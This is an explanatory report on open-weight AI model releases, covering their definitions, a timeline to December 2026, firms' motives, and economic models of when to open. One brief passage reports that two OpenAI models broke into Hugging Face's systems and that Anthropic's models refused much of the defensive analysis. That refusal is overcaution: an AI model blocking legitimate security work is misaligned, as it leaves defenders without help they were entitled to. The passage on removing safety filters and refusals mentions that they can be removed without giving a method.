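# Norm diffusion and strategic incentives behind open-weight model releases

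## What an open-weight release is and how the practice has developed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer usually does not release the training data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or a paid interface. Both practices are common among companies that build large language models, which write text and computer code on request. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey from September 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some way.

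### Weights and what a person can do with them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from three pieces of code. The architecture specifies the model's layers and the connections between them, the training code adjusts the weights, and the inference code runs the finished model. A developer can publish or withhold each of these four separately. The weights are the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, whereas outside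 programmers can easily write their own inference code.

Research needs a stricter definition of "open-weight", and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives one. The developer must provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability the model gives to every possible output. A customer of a closed model typically sees the reply but not the full set of probabilities behind it.

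Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five properties that distinguish open models. Three of them give users more freedom. More people can access the model. They can modify it by fine-tuning (training it further on their own examples), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware) or pruning (removing parts of it). They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank does not have to send its records to the developer. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but they set the terms and can inspect the data customers supply.

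The other two properties are that the developer cannot withdraw the model and, by default, cannot see what people do with it. This loss of control weakens safeguards. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of inference code. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them.

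A user may have permission to run a model but lack the hardware. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), that model has 816 billion parameters and fits on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, impractical to run locally at 2.8 trillion parameters. Users can instead pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Meta's announcement lists seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day. A customer who dislikes one provider can use the same model through another, which is often impossible with a closed model.

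### Why nobody can take a release back

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a company running a closed model can still update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down after launch. A company that releases a model's weights can't apply any of these measures to copies that other people have downloaded.

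A developer cannot recall model weights once other people have copies. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and Seger and colleagues write that a week later they had leaked onto the public internet. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers, though not to anyone who has kept a copy or knows someone who has. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep using the old one.

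A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. If it releases the weights and then retreats from openness, it can withhold only its future models, because those it has already released stay in circulation.

### Degrees of openness

Several arrangements lie between total secrecy and total disclosure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels. The table below lists them with examples from that paper and from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

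| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps not know that the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged release | Use successive versions as the developer lets them out | GPT-2 (OpenAI), in 2019 |
| Hosted access | Type requests into the developer's application | Midjourney |
| API access | Send requests from other software, sometimes fine-tune | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
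| Downloadable | Download, run and modify the weights, but not see everything behind them | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Download the weights, the training data and the code | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Staged release does not fit neatly on the scale because it describes a schedule more than an amount of access. GPT-2 began as a staged release and ended up downloadable. Developers also do not always keep to their schedules. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

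For firms' strategy, the most important distinction is between offering a model through an API and letting users download its weights, because a developer gives up exclusive control once the weights can be downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues use the same distinction to separate open models from closed ones. They call this two-way split reductive but useful, and their definition allows an open model to carry restrictions on its use.

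Those restrictions sit in the licence, the contract that comes with the download. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, separates permissive licences from custom ones. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek's models or Apache 2.0 on OpenAI's gpt-oss, let people use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions, such as a separate agreement for companies above a revenue threshold, a branding requirement, or a list of forbidden uses. Meta's Llama 2 licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other language models. Courts have tested few of these terms, and RedMonk points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all. Such conditions probably constrain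 a large company with a legal department far more than an anonymous user with bad intentions.

"Open source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", although companies and journalists often use the two interchangeably. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Under this definition, an AI system is open source only if people can freely obtain all the necessary code, data and parameters under legal terms the organisation approves. According to a presentation of the definition from the OSPO Alliance (2025), the data requirement covers a complete list of the data used, plus the dataset itself where the law allows, and Llama and many other commercial models do not comply with the definition.

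DeepSeek R1 is open-weight in this sense but not open-source, because anyone can download the model under a permissive licence but not its training data. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 comes close to the full standard. Its developers released the weights and training code under Apache 2.0, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) identifies every training dataset, all of them public. However, people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus, so it falls short of Solaiman's fully open level, which allows no conditions on access. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between R1 and Apertus, since the company releases much of the training data but not all of it.

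Few prominent releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. When a company announces an "open source" model, it is therefore safest to assume that it means downloadable weights.

### From GPT-2 to December 2026

Publishing weights is the older habit. The developers of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, distributed it with its weights in 2012, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-1 in June 2018. What changed in 2019 was that a developer held back a language model and gave public reasons for doing so. The main events since then, with most dates from 2022 to July 2026 following Lambert's timelines, are these:

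- **2019:** OpenAI withheld GPT-2, then released it in four sizes over nine months.
- **2020:** OpenAI offered its successor, GPT-3, through an API only.
- **May 2022:** Meta shared OPT, a model for researchers.
- **July 2022:** BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, published BLOOM with its data and code.
- **February 2023:** Meta gave selected researchers LLaMA.
- **July 2023:** Meta opened Llama 2 to the public.
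- **September 2023:** The French start-up Mistral published Mistral 7B.
- **July 2024:** Meta published Llama 3.1.
- **December 2024:** The Chinese company DeepSeek published V3.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- **April 2025:** Alibaba published the Qwen3 family.
- **July 2025:** Two more Chinese developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, published Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.
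- **August 2025:** OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open weights since GPT-2.
- **April 2026:** Meta launched Muse Spark, in The Decoder's account its first AI model without open weights.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot published Kimi K3.
- **August 2026:** Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a family of small models, with weights to follow.
- **October 2026:** Meta published Muse Spark Open but, as Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports, kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed.
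- **December 2026:** Amazon published Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model.

Companies decide whether to release weights model by model, so they can be sorted only roughly into open and closed camps. Anthropic is on the closed side and sells access to its Claude models. OpenAI and Google also keep their strongest models closed, but OpenAI has released gpt-oss with open weights, and Google publishes a smaller open family, Gemma, alongside its closed Gemini. Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia have built their reputations partly on open weights, and Meta has been on both sides within a single year. RedMonk observes that the largest and best open models of 2026 were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

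A company may announce a model long before anyone can download it. RedMonk puts the delay for Llama 3.1 at 96 days, and Meta never released the weights of a later model, Behemoth. Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model. Because a rival can react to either the announcement or the release of the weights, researchers studying whether one release prompted another have to choose which date to use.

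### Motive, influence and effect

Solaiman looked at releases up to 2022 and saw large companies moving towards closed models, but could not tell whether openness elsewhere would press them to change. Debates about open models often conflate this question of influence with questions about motive and effect.

A firm's motive for releasing a model's weights depends on its own costs, income and beliefs. Nvidia, for example, sells hardware, and according to RedMonk, its margins can cover the cost of a free model that helps sell more hardware. Nvidia would have this reason to release models even if no other developer followed its example.

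Other developers may respond to an open-weight release because a free competing model threatens their sales. Or they may come to share a release norm, an expectation about whether to publish weights that affects their decisions beyond considerations of profit. The spread of such a norm is called norm diffusion, and it is harder to observe than a price cut.

How much a release changes who has which capabilities depends on the release counterfactual, meaning what other developers would have published if this one had kept its model closed. If a comparable open model was due six weeks later anyway, the release made the capability available six weeks earlier. A firm can open a model for purely selfish reasons and still give many people a capability a year early, and it can lead other firms to open their models with little effect if they already had similar ones ready to publish.

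Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, Meta returned to open weights between August and October, and Amazon followed in December. The order of events does not prove that a Chinese release pushed two American companies into opening their models, though Meta's own words lend that explanation some support. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay in August that presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

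But Zuckerberg had already promised in April that the Muse family would include new open-source models, on the day Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Kimi K3 came out three months later, so its release cannot have caused that plan, though it may have changed the plan's timing or scale. RedMonk quotes a description of Muse Spark from the spring as "not suitable for open sourcing", but by August Meta was promising to open version 1.2. Earlier Chinese releases, such as Zhipu's GLM-5 in February, could have shaped the April promise.

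Amazon's release is even weaker evidence of imitation. When it announced Ergo, Amazon (2026) said customers had told it that open weights put them in control of their AI, a reason unrelated to what rivals were doing. A company's account of its own motives is not conclusive, but if several companies faced the same demand at once, they would produce the same series of releases without influencing one another. Attributing Meta's decision to Moonshot would require evidence of what Meta intended for Muse Spark in June, before Kimi K3 was public, and the order of the releases does not provide it.

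## What a developer gains and loses by releasing weights

A developer that publishes weights gives away the expensive part of its model. This makes commercial sense only if the release brings in money, talent or influence in some other way. Most of the proposed ways come from the history of free software, and some suit AI models better than others.

### Selling something else

In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky asked why companies with shareholders were paying engineers to write free software. His answer rests on complements, which are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company wants its product's complements to sell at the lowest sustainable price. This happens when many suppliers offer interchangeable versions.

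Suppose a firm would pay up to $10 to have a model process a batch of contracts. The computing costs $4, and a closed developer charges another $7 for the model. At $11 the firm does not buy, and the computing seller earns nothing. If the model is free, the firm buys the computing, and the seller could raise its price to as much as $10.

Spolsky's examples include IBM, which documented the interfaces of its personal computer so that other manufacturers could make cheap add-in cards for it. He admits that some of his cases fit his argument poorly. Netscape opened its browser's code when Microsoft was already giving a browser away, and he thinks Netscape's managers more likely just went along with whatever their programmers proposed. Sun sold hardware but promoted Java, which let programs run on any machine and so made Sun's hardware easier to replace. Companies do not always act in their own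 interest, so a motive that would make sense for a firm may not be the one it had.

Nvidia, whose free models help it sell chips, fits the theory best. Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, calls it the one company with a great reason to be open, and says it learns what to design next from people who build on open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, so Nvidia has reason to want other buyers. But Nvidia gains from any good open model, whoever trains it, so the theory better explains why it defends Chinese open models than why it pays to build its own.

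Amazon and Alibaba rent out computing, and a free model brings them customers who need machines to run it. Those customers can also take the weights to a cheaper host. Some developers try to recover part of this loss by claiming a share of what inference providers earn, using a licence condition called a revenue gate. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the gate on Muse Spark Open, under which companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement.

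The complements argument is weaker for Meta. People do not buy a language model along with Facebook, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. A model is closer to an ingredient that Meta needs for its assistants and feeds. Interconnects considers the argument hard to sustain for Llama now that competing well costs billions of dollars.

### Outside developers, recruits and attention

Meta said early on that it released weights because other people would improve its models. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, on the release of Llama 2: "Openness isn't altruism". Outsiders find flaws, write tools and work out how to run a model more cheaply. If they do this work on Llama, Meta's engineers can adopt it with little adjustment. Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta had gained this way from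 PyTorch, its free software for building AI models, because outside researchers who used it produced work that Meta could adopt.

Osborne looked for such motives in 43 AI software projects that companies and other organisations had donated to foundations run by the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. He read the donors' pitches and announcements, interviewed ten project maintainers and two foundation employees, and received questionnaires from 16 projects. All 16 said that attracting new contributors mattered. Other common motives were wider adoption (88%), the company's reputation (75%), faster development (69%) and influence over industry standards (63%). The sample is small, and Osborne discloses that he worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor.

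Osborne expects most of these motives to apply to model releases too, but the benefit from contributors probably shrinks. When a programmer sends a correction to a software project, its maintainers can add it the same day. Fine-tuning an open model produces a separate set of weights, which the original developer can't easily merge into its next version. The developer gets ideas, tools and bug reports instead. Even in software, the help developers hope for may not arrive. Osborne cites a study of PyTorch by Yue and Nagle, who found no net increase in activity after Meta handed the project to a foundation. Meta's own contributions fell, while those from chip makers and other companies selling complementary products rose.

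Osborne's doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examines how competing companies work together on PyTorch and two other AI projects. Earlier research on open-source software identifies sharing development costs as a common reason for such cooperation. Model developers have less opportunity to share costs this way, because they usually release a model only after paying to train it.

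Openness also helps with hiring. Engineers can show future employers what they have built, and recruits arrive already knowing the company's tools. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made a similar point about models in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, saying that open source earned respect and attracted talented people. He called it a cultural choice more than a commercial one. Managers do not always make the decision to open a project. In Osborne's questionnaire, 38% of respondents said developers had driven the donation from below, while 44% said managers had decided on it.

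A latecomer can gain attention quickly by releasing weights. Interconnects observes that a company can win substantial use and a reputation with one good open model, without a marketing campaign or contracts with large customers. Muse Spark Open is an example. Lambert ranks it below the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 but well ahead of every other American open model. As a closed product, it would have been one of several models trailing the leaders.

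### Rivals' prices and government favour

A company that cannot outsell a rival can try to lower what the rival can charge by releasing a free alternative. Two of Osborne's interviewees thought Meta had given PyTorch to a foundation to eliminate TensorFlow, Google's competing software, though neither worked at Meta. This tactic works only if customers see the free product as a substitute. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that use of open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative price and capability, so at least some customers see them as substitutes. Driving down prices also hurts the company that does it, unless it earns its money elsewhere.

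Releasing weights can also help a developer seek government support. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), both the United States and China support open models at home, and China also promotes open-source communities abroad, especially in the Global South. A company that publishes weights can therefore present itself as serving national policy. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) thinks Meta hopes its return to openness will give it a political argument for government support.

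In July 2026, as American officials considered banning Chinese open models, Nvidia's chief executive promoted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories ask policymakers to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and avoid premature restrictions on open models. Nvidia's copy lists 25 original signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI had joined. Signing did not commit a company to publishing a model, so a signature is little evidence of what it will release.

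Some rules reward openness directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 waives both duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

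The largest open models may not qualify for the waiver, which excludes models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would exceed the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model today. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, models also don't qualify if their licences restrict use above a certain scale or require separate commercial terms. The waiver therefore mostly benefits developers who release smaller models under permissive licences.

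The advantage of openness is less clear under China's draft export controls of October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese company that wants foreigners to run a restricted model on their own servers would therefore face fewer obstacles if it released the weights. But the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs. A company that sells hosted access from China would need no export licence, which gives it a reason to keep the weights in China.

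### What a release costs

Lost sales are the most direct cost. An inference provider that hosts someone else's open model pays for computing but has no training costs to recover, so it can undercut the developer. According to Interconnects, releasing the weights "would be business suicide" for a company that sells hosted access. The danger is smaller when customers pay for more than the model. Moonshot and Zhipu sell subscriptions to coding services built on their own open models, and demand is high because most people prefer a cheap, ready-made interface to running a model themselves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists other sources of income for open developers, such as adapting models for individual customers and building agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

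Competitors can study the published architecture and train the weights further for their own products. They can also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. How much the developer loses depends on its lead over these competitors. A company well behind the frontier (the highest capability level of any publicly available model) reveals little that its strongest rivals lack.

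Misuse is another drawback. In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited developers' loss of control as a reason open models may carry more risk than closed ones, though he opposed banning them. The industry letter also concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But other people would suffer most of the harm, so misuse would hurt a company mainly through damage to its reputation and the threat of regulation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open models.

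Some developers do take precautions. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and Lambert estimates that this lowered the model's score by only one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

Publishing weights can also help copyright owners gather evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to successive words to show that it had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. A closed developer may have copied just as much, but outsiders would find it harder to prove without access to its model's probabilities.

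### Zuckerberg's essays of 2024 and 2026

Mark Zuckerberg has argued for openness at length twice, and his reasons changed between the two. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1, he predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as the free operating system Linux had overtaken commercial versions of Unix.

Much of Zuckerberg's 2024 essay explains what Meta would gain. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI too. Meta had saved billions of dollars by sharing its data-centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so a release would not undercut its revenue, and that competition was too close for any one release to give away a large advantage. He also appealed to the public interest,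 claiming that open source was needed to stop power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Meta's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, focuses on that public argument. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had an AI lawyer far better than any human, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that safety depends on a balance of power.

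This is an argument for wide access, which a free closed app also provides. It requires open weights only if the company behind the app is one of the powers that people need to balance. The essay proposes other checks on Meta's own power: a private mode in which Meta cannot see users' information, and a board of directors that approves the safety criteria for releases. On open models, Zuckerberg commits only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

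The 2024 business case for releasing weights is also somewhat weaker now. Zuckerberg now calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which is a reason to keep the best weights private. The 2026 essay describes an auction in which users would pay for extra computing, so a free copy of a leading model could compete with something Meta sells.

In 2024 he argued that closing American models would not keep China from getting them. As of 2026, he supports export controls on chips, opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and asks for looser American rules on training data and distillation. Looser rules would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones.

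### Matching motives to firms

The table compares each company's stated reason with what its income would lead one to expect. Alibaba's reason comes from its chief executive, Eddie Wu, who said in 2025 that the company wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. Mistral's comes from the July letter, which it signed at the start. OpenAI's comes from remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, as reported by Forlini. Brockman was discussing a possible ban on Chinese models, so his remarks are weak evidence of why OpenAI published gpt-oss.

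| Firm | Stated reason | Main sources of money | What these predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Balance of power, American leadership | Advertising | Open models that do not set its own products apart |
| Alibaba | Becoming the standard platform | Online retail, cloud | Open models that bring work to its cloud |
| DeepSeek | Culture, respect, talent | A hedge fund's backing, cheap API access | Openness while outside money covers the costs |
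| Mistral | Competition, customer control | Services and access for businesses | Open models for attention, paid adaptation and hosting |
| Nvidia | Safety, innovation, national sovereignty | Chips | Support for all open models, including other firms' |
| Amazon | Customers want control | Online retail, cloud | Open models that bring work to its cloud |
| OpenAI | Wide access | Subscriptions, API access | Open models too weak to replace what it sells |

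Amazon and Nvidia's stated and financial reasons would both lead them to release weights, so it is impossible to tell from their releases which matters more. DeepSeek's releases are harder to explain by income alone, because it sells access to models that it also gives away. However, its low prices leave other hosts little room to undercut it, and its founder's hope of attracting talent is also self-interested.

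### Conviction and self-interest

Forlini doubts the public-spirited language on all sides of the debate about Chinese models, since everyone who spoke against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. That is a reason for caution, but people can believe arguments that also serve their business. Interconnects comes close to the opposite view, describing most of the open releases that followed DeepSeek R1 as driven by "hope, principle, or generosity", because very few businesses had a real financial reason to make them.

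The scientific argument for openness is that researchers cannot properly check or build on a model without access to its internals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders can adapt open models to minority languages that large companies neglect. Ai2, a non-profit institute, acts on the scientific argument by publishing the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Most companies that release models publish only the weights, which suggests that science is not their main motive.

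An attack in July 2026 illustrates the case against concentration. Two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Brookings, the company asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safety rules treated studying an exploit like launching one. A version of Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 completed the analysis. Amodei doubts that openness will generally favour defenders. In biology, he fears that someone might quickly use a capable model to make a pandemic virus, while building defences would take years. Osborne's separate objection is that free models leave chips, data and computing in the same few hands.

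The freedom argument comes from the free software movement of the 1980s. Lambert summarises the movement's first demand as the right to run a program for any purpose. DeepSeek's MIT licence grants that right, but Muse Spark Open's licence does not, because it forbids certain uses and has a revenue gate. A licence is better evidence of a company's motives than an essay, because each restriction shows something the company was unwilling to give up.

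What a company does when it reaches the frontier is even more revealing, because it then has the most to lose from openness. In August 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, quoted in The Week's *Meta*, wrote that Meta lacked a powerful closed model only because it had "failed to build a competitive one". Two months later Meta had Muse Wonder, which Lambert places behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests, and it kept that model closed, as one would expect from Lee's explanation.

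Meta could be withholding its strongest model, Muse Wonder, to protect sales or because it sincerely worries about misuse. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open as AI became more powerful. If another developer published weights of similar capability, withholding Muse Wonder would do little to prevent misuse but would still protect Meta's sales, so Meta's choice at that point would help show which motive mattered more. This test would not work on Nvidia, which would profit from open weights at any level of capability.

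## Economic models of the choice between open and closed

Economists have built models that compare the gains and losses from releasing weights. Researchers can use these models to work out what would make a firm switch from closed to open, and whether a competitor's release would be enough.

### Waiting as an option

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, models a firm that owns a language model and some of the applications that could use it, while other firms own the rest. If the model stays closed, the owner can charge those firms for access. If the owner publishes the weights, it loses that income immediately, but outsiders' research improves the technology faster, which benefits the owner's applications over time.

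Each period, the firm compares the value of an opened model with the value of a closed one. Leaving aside how Habibi specifies demand and growth, the two values have this form:

V<sup>O</sup>(q) = π<sup>O</sup>(q) + β E[V<sup>O</sup>(q′)]

V<sup>C</sup>(q, q<sub>B</sub>) = π<sup>C</sup>(q, q<sub>B</sub>) + β E[max{V<sup>O</sup>(q′), V<sup>C</sup>(q′, q<sub>B</sub>′)}]

- **q** is the quality of the firm's model, and **q<sub>B</sub>** is the quality of the best open alternative.
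- **V<sup>O</sup>** and **V<sup>C</sup>** are what the model is worth to the firm, now and in future, when open and when closed.
- **π<sup>O</sup>** and **π<sup>C</sup>** are the profits of the current period alone.
- **β**, a number between 0 and 1, makes later money count for less.
- **E** is the average over possible outcomes, and a prime (′) marks next period's value.

These are Bellman equations, which split the value of a position into what it earns now and what the next position will be worth. The firm opens its model when V<sup>O</sup>(q) is greater than V<sup>C</sup>(q, q<sub>B</sub>).

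The equation for a closed model contains a maximum because the firm can choose again next period. A firm that has opened its model cannot, because a release is permanent. A firm that waits gives up one period of the benefits of openness but keeps the option to open later. Staying closed can therefore be sensible even in a period when opening would have earned more.

Customers will pay for a closed model only to the extent that it does something the best free one cannot, so when another developer publishes a better open model, q<sub>B</sub> rises and closed profit falls. The value of opening stays the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests how large this effect could be. Over its sample, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the paper's demand model, a change of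 that size raises the calculated share of demand going to alternatives outside the closed developers from 19% to 39%.

Habibi also finds that a firm's willingness to open rises and then falls with its share of the applications that can use the model. A simplified calculation gives the same shape. If a firm owns a share s of these applications, its gain from a better model is proportional to s, but the outside help it can expect is proportional to 1 − s, because it is the owners of the other applications who have a reason to improve the model. The benefit of opening is then proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest at one half and small at both extremes. A start-up with no applications would be giving away its only product, and a company that owned nearly every application would have few outsiders to learn from.

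### An invented example of a competitive response

The following numbers are invented. A closed model earns a firm 10 a year for each point by which it leads the best open model on some test. An open model is worth 60 a year to the firm, whatever the lead. With a lead of 10 points, the firm earns 100 by staying closed and would get 60 by opening, so it stays closed. Then a rival releases an open model that cuts the lead to 4 points. Staying closed would now earn 40, so the firm opens its model.

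One release led to another without any norm. The firm opened its model because its lead had fallen below 6 points, the level at which opening and staying closed earn it the same amount.

The effect can spread to other developers. Suppose the best open model originally scored 50, the firm's model scored 60 and the rival's new open model scores 56. A third developer has a closed model that scores 64. After the rival's release, it still leads by 8 points, which is worth 80 a year, so it stays closed. But once the firm opens its own model at 60, the third developer's lead falls to 4 points and it opens too. A fourth developer at 75 would still lead by 11 points and stay closed. An observer would see three open releases in a row and one developer that stayed closed, which is also roughly what the spread of a norm might look like.

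The calculation so far assumes that the firm expects its lead to stay the same. The result can change if the firm has a 5-point lead and is training a new model that will leave it with a lead of either 10 points or zero next year, with equal probability. Over two years, ignoring β, opening now earns 60 + 60 = 120. Waiting earns 50 this year. Next year the firm earns 100 if the training succeeds, and if it fails, the firm opens and earns 60. The average for next year is 80, so waiting is worth 50 + 80 = 130 and the firm stays closed this year.

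If the firm had to commit to staying closed for both years, it would earn nothing after a failure. Its expected total would be 100, and it would open at once. The option to open later is worth 30, enough to reverse the decision, and it lowers the break-even lead from 6 points to 4. Two firms with the same lead could therefore respond differently to the same rival release because one of them has a promising model in training, which outsiders usually cannot see.

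### Setting the fee and the openness together

In Habibi's model the firm either opens or does not. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree and has the developer set a price at the same time. The model has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sells access to its model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts that model and sells an application to users. In the second period an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer can switch.

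- **w<sub>1</sub>** is the incumbent's first-period licence fee per unit of use, either high (w<sub>H</sub>) or low (w<sub>L</sub>).
- **η<sub>1</sub>** is its first-period openness, from 0 up to a maximum η̄.
- **Q<sub>1</sub>** is the deployer's effort on adapting the model in the first period. It also equals the quality of the application and the amount people use it.
- **r** is the deployer's revenue per unit of use.
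- **c** sets how expensive adaptation is.
- **k** is the strength of the data flywheel.

In the first period the deployer earns (r − w<sub>1</sub>)Q<sub>1</sub> − cQ<sub>1</sub>²/(1 + η<sub>1</sub>). Its most profitable effort is

Q<sub>1</sub> = (1 + η<sub>1</sub>)(r − w<sub>1</sub>) / 2c

so it does more work when the model is more open or the fee is lower.

The data flywheel is what the deployer learns from this work. As people use the application, the deployer's engineers find out where the model fails and how to test and prompt it. In the second period, this experience divides the cost of adapting the same model by 1 + kQ<sub>1</sub>. The name can mislead, because usage does not improve the incumbent's model itself in this economic model.

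Openness in the first period also helps the entrant, because it divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η<sub>1</sub>. Xu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and a DeepSeek model built on it. The same free software can fine-tune both, so a company that has set up data processing and tests for Qwen can reuse much of that work if it switches to the DeepSeek model.

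In the second period both developers charge the low fee and choose maximum openness, since neither has a later period to protect. The deployer therefore only has to compare the two savings, and it stays with the incumbent if

kQ<sub>1</sub> ≥ η<sub>1</sub>

The incumbent has three sensible strategies. Under *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully, and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under *Defend*, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under *Dominate*, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience with it, which allows the incumbent to be more open without losing the deployer.

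The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its sets of example values (r = 5, c = 1, w<sub>H</sub> = 2.5, w<sub>L</sub> = 0.5, η̄ = 1.5).

| Flywheel strength k | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period effort | Incumbent's total profit | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.8 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.9 | Incumbent |
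| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 9.5 | Incumbent |

Openness falls sharply and then recovers as the flywheel gets stronger. A developer that has opened its model may therefore be confident of keeping its customers, or it may have given up on keeping them. The price it charges would help distinguish the two cases.

### The openness trap

In this model, a law that requires full openness helps deployers and users when the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend. The fee stays the same, adaptation gets cheaper, and the deployer can move to an entrant whose model is easier to adapt.

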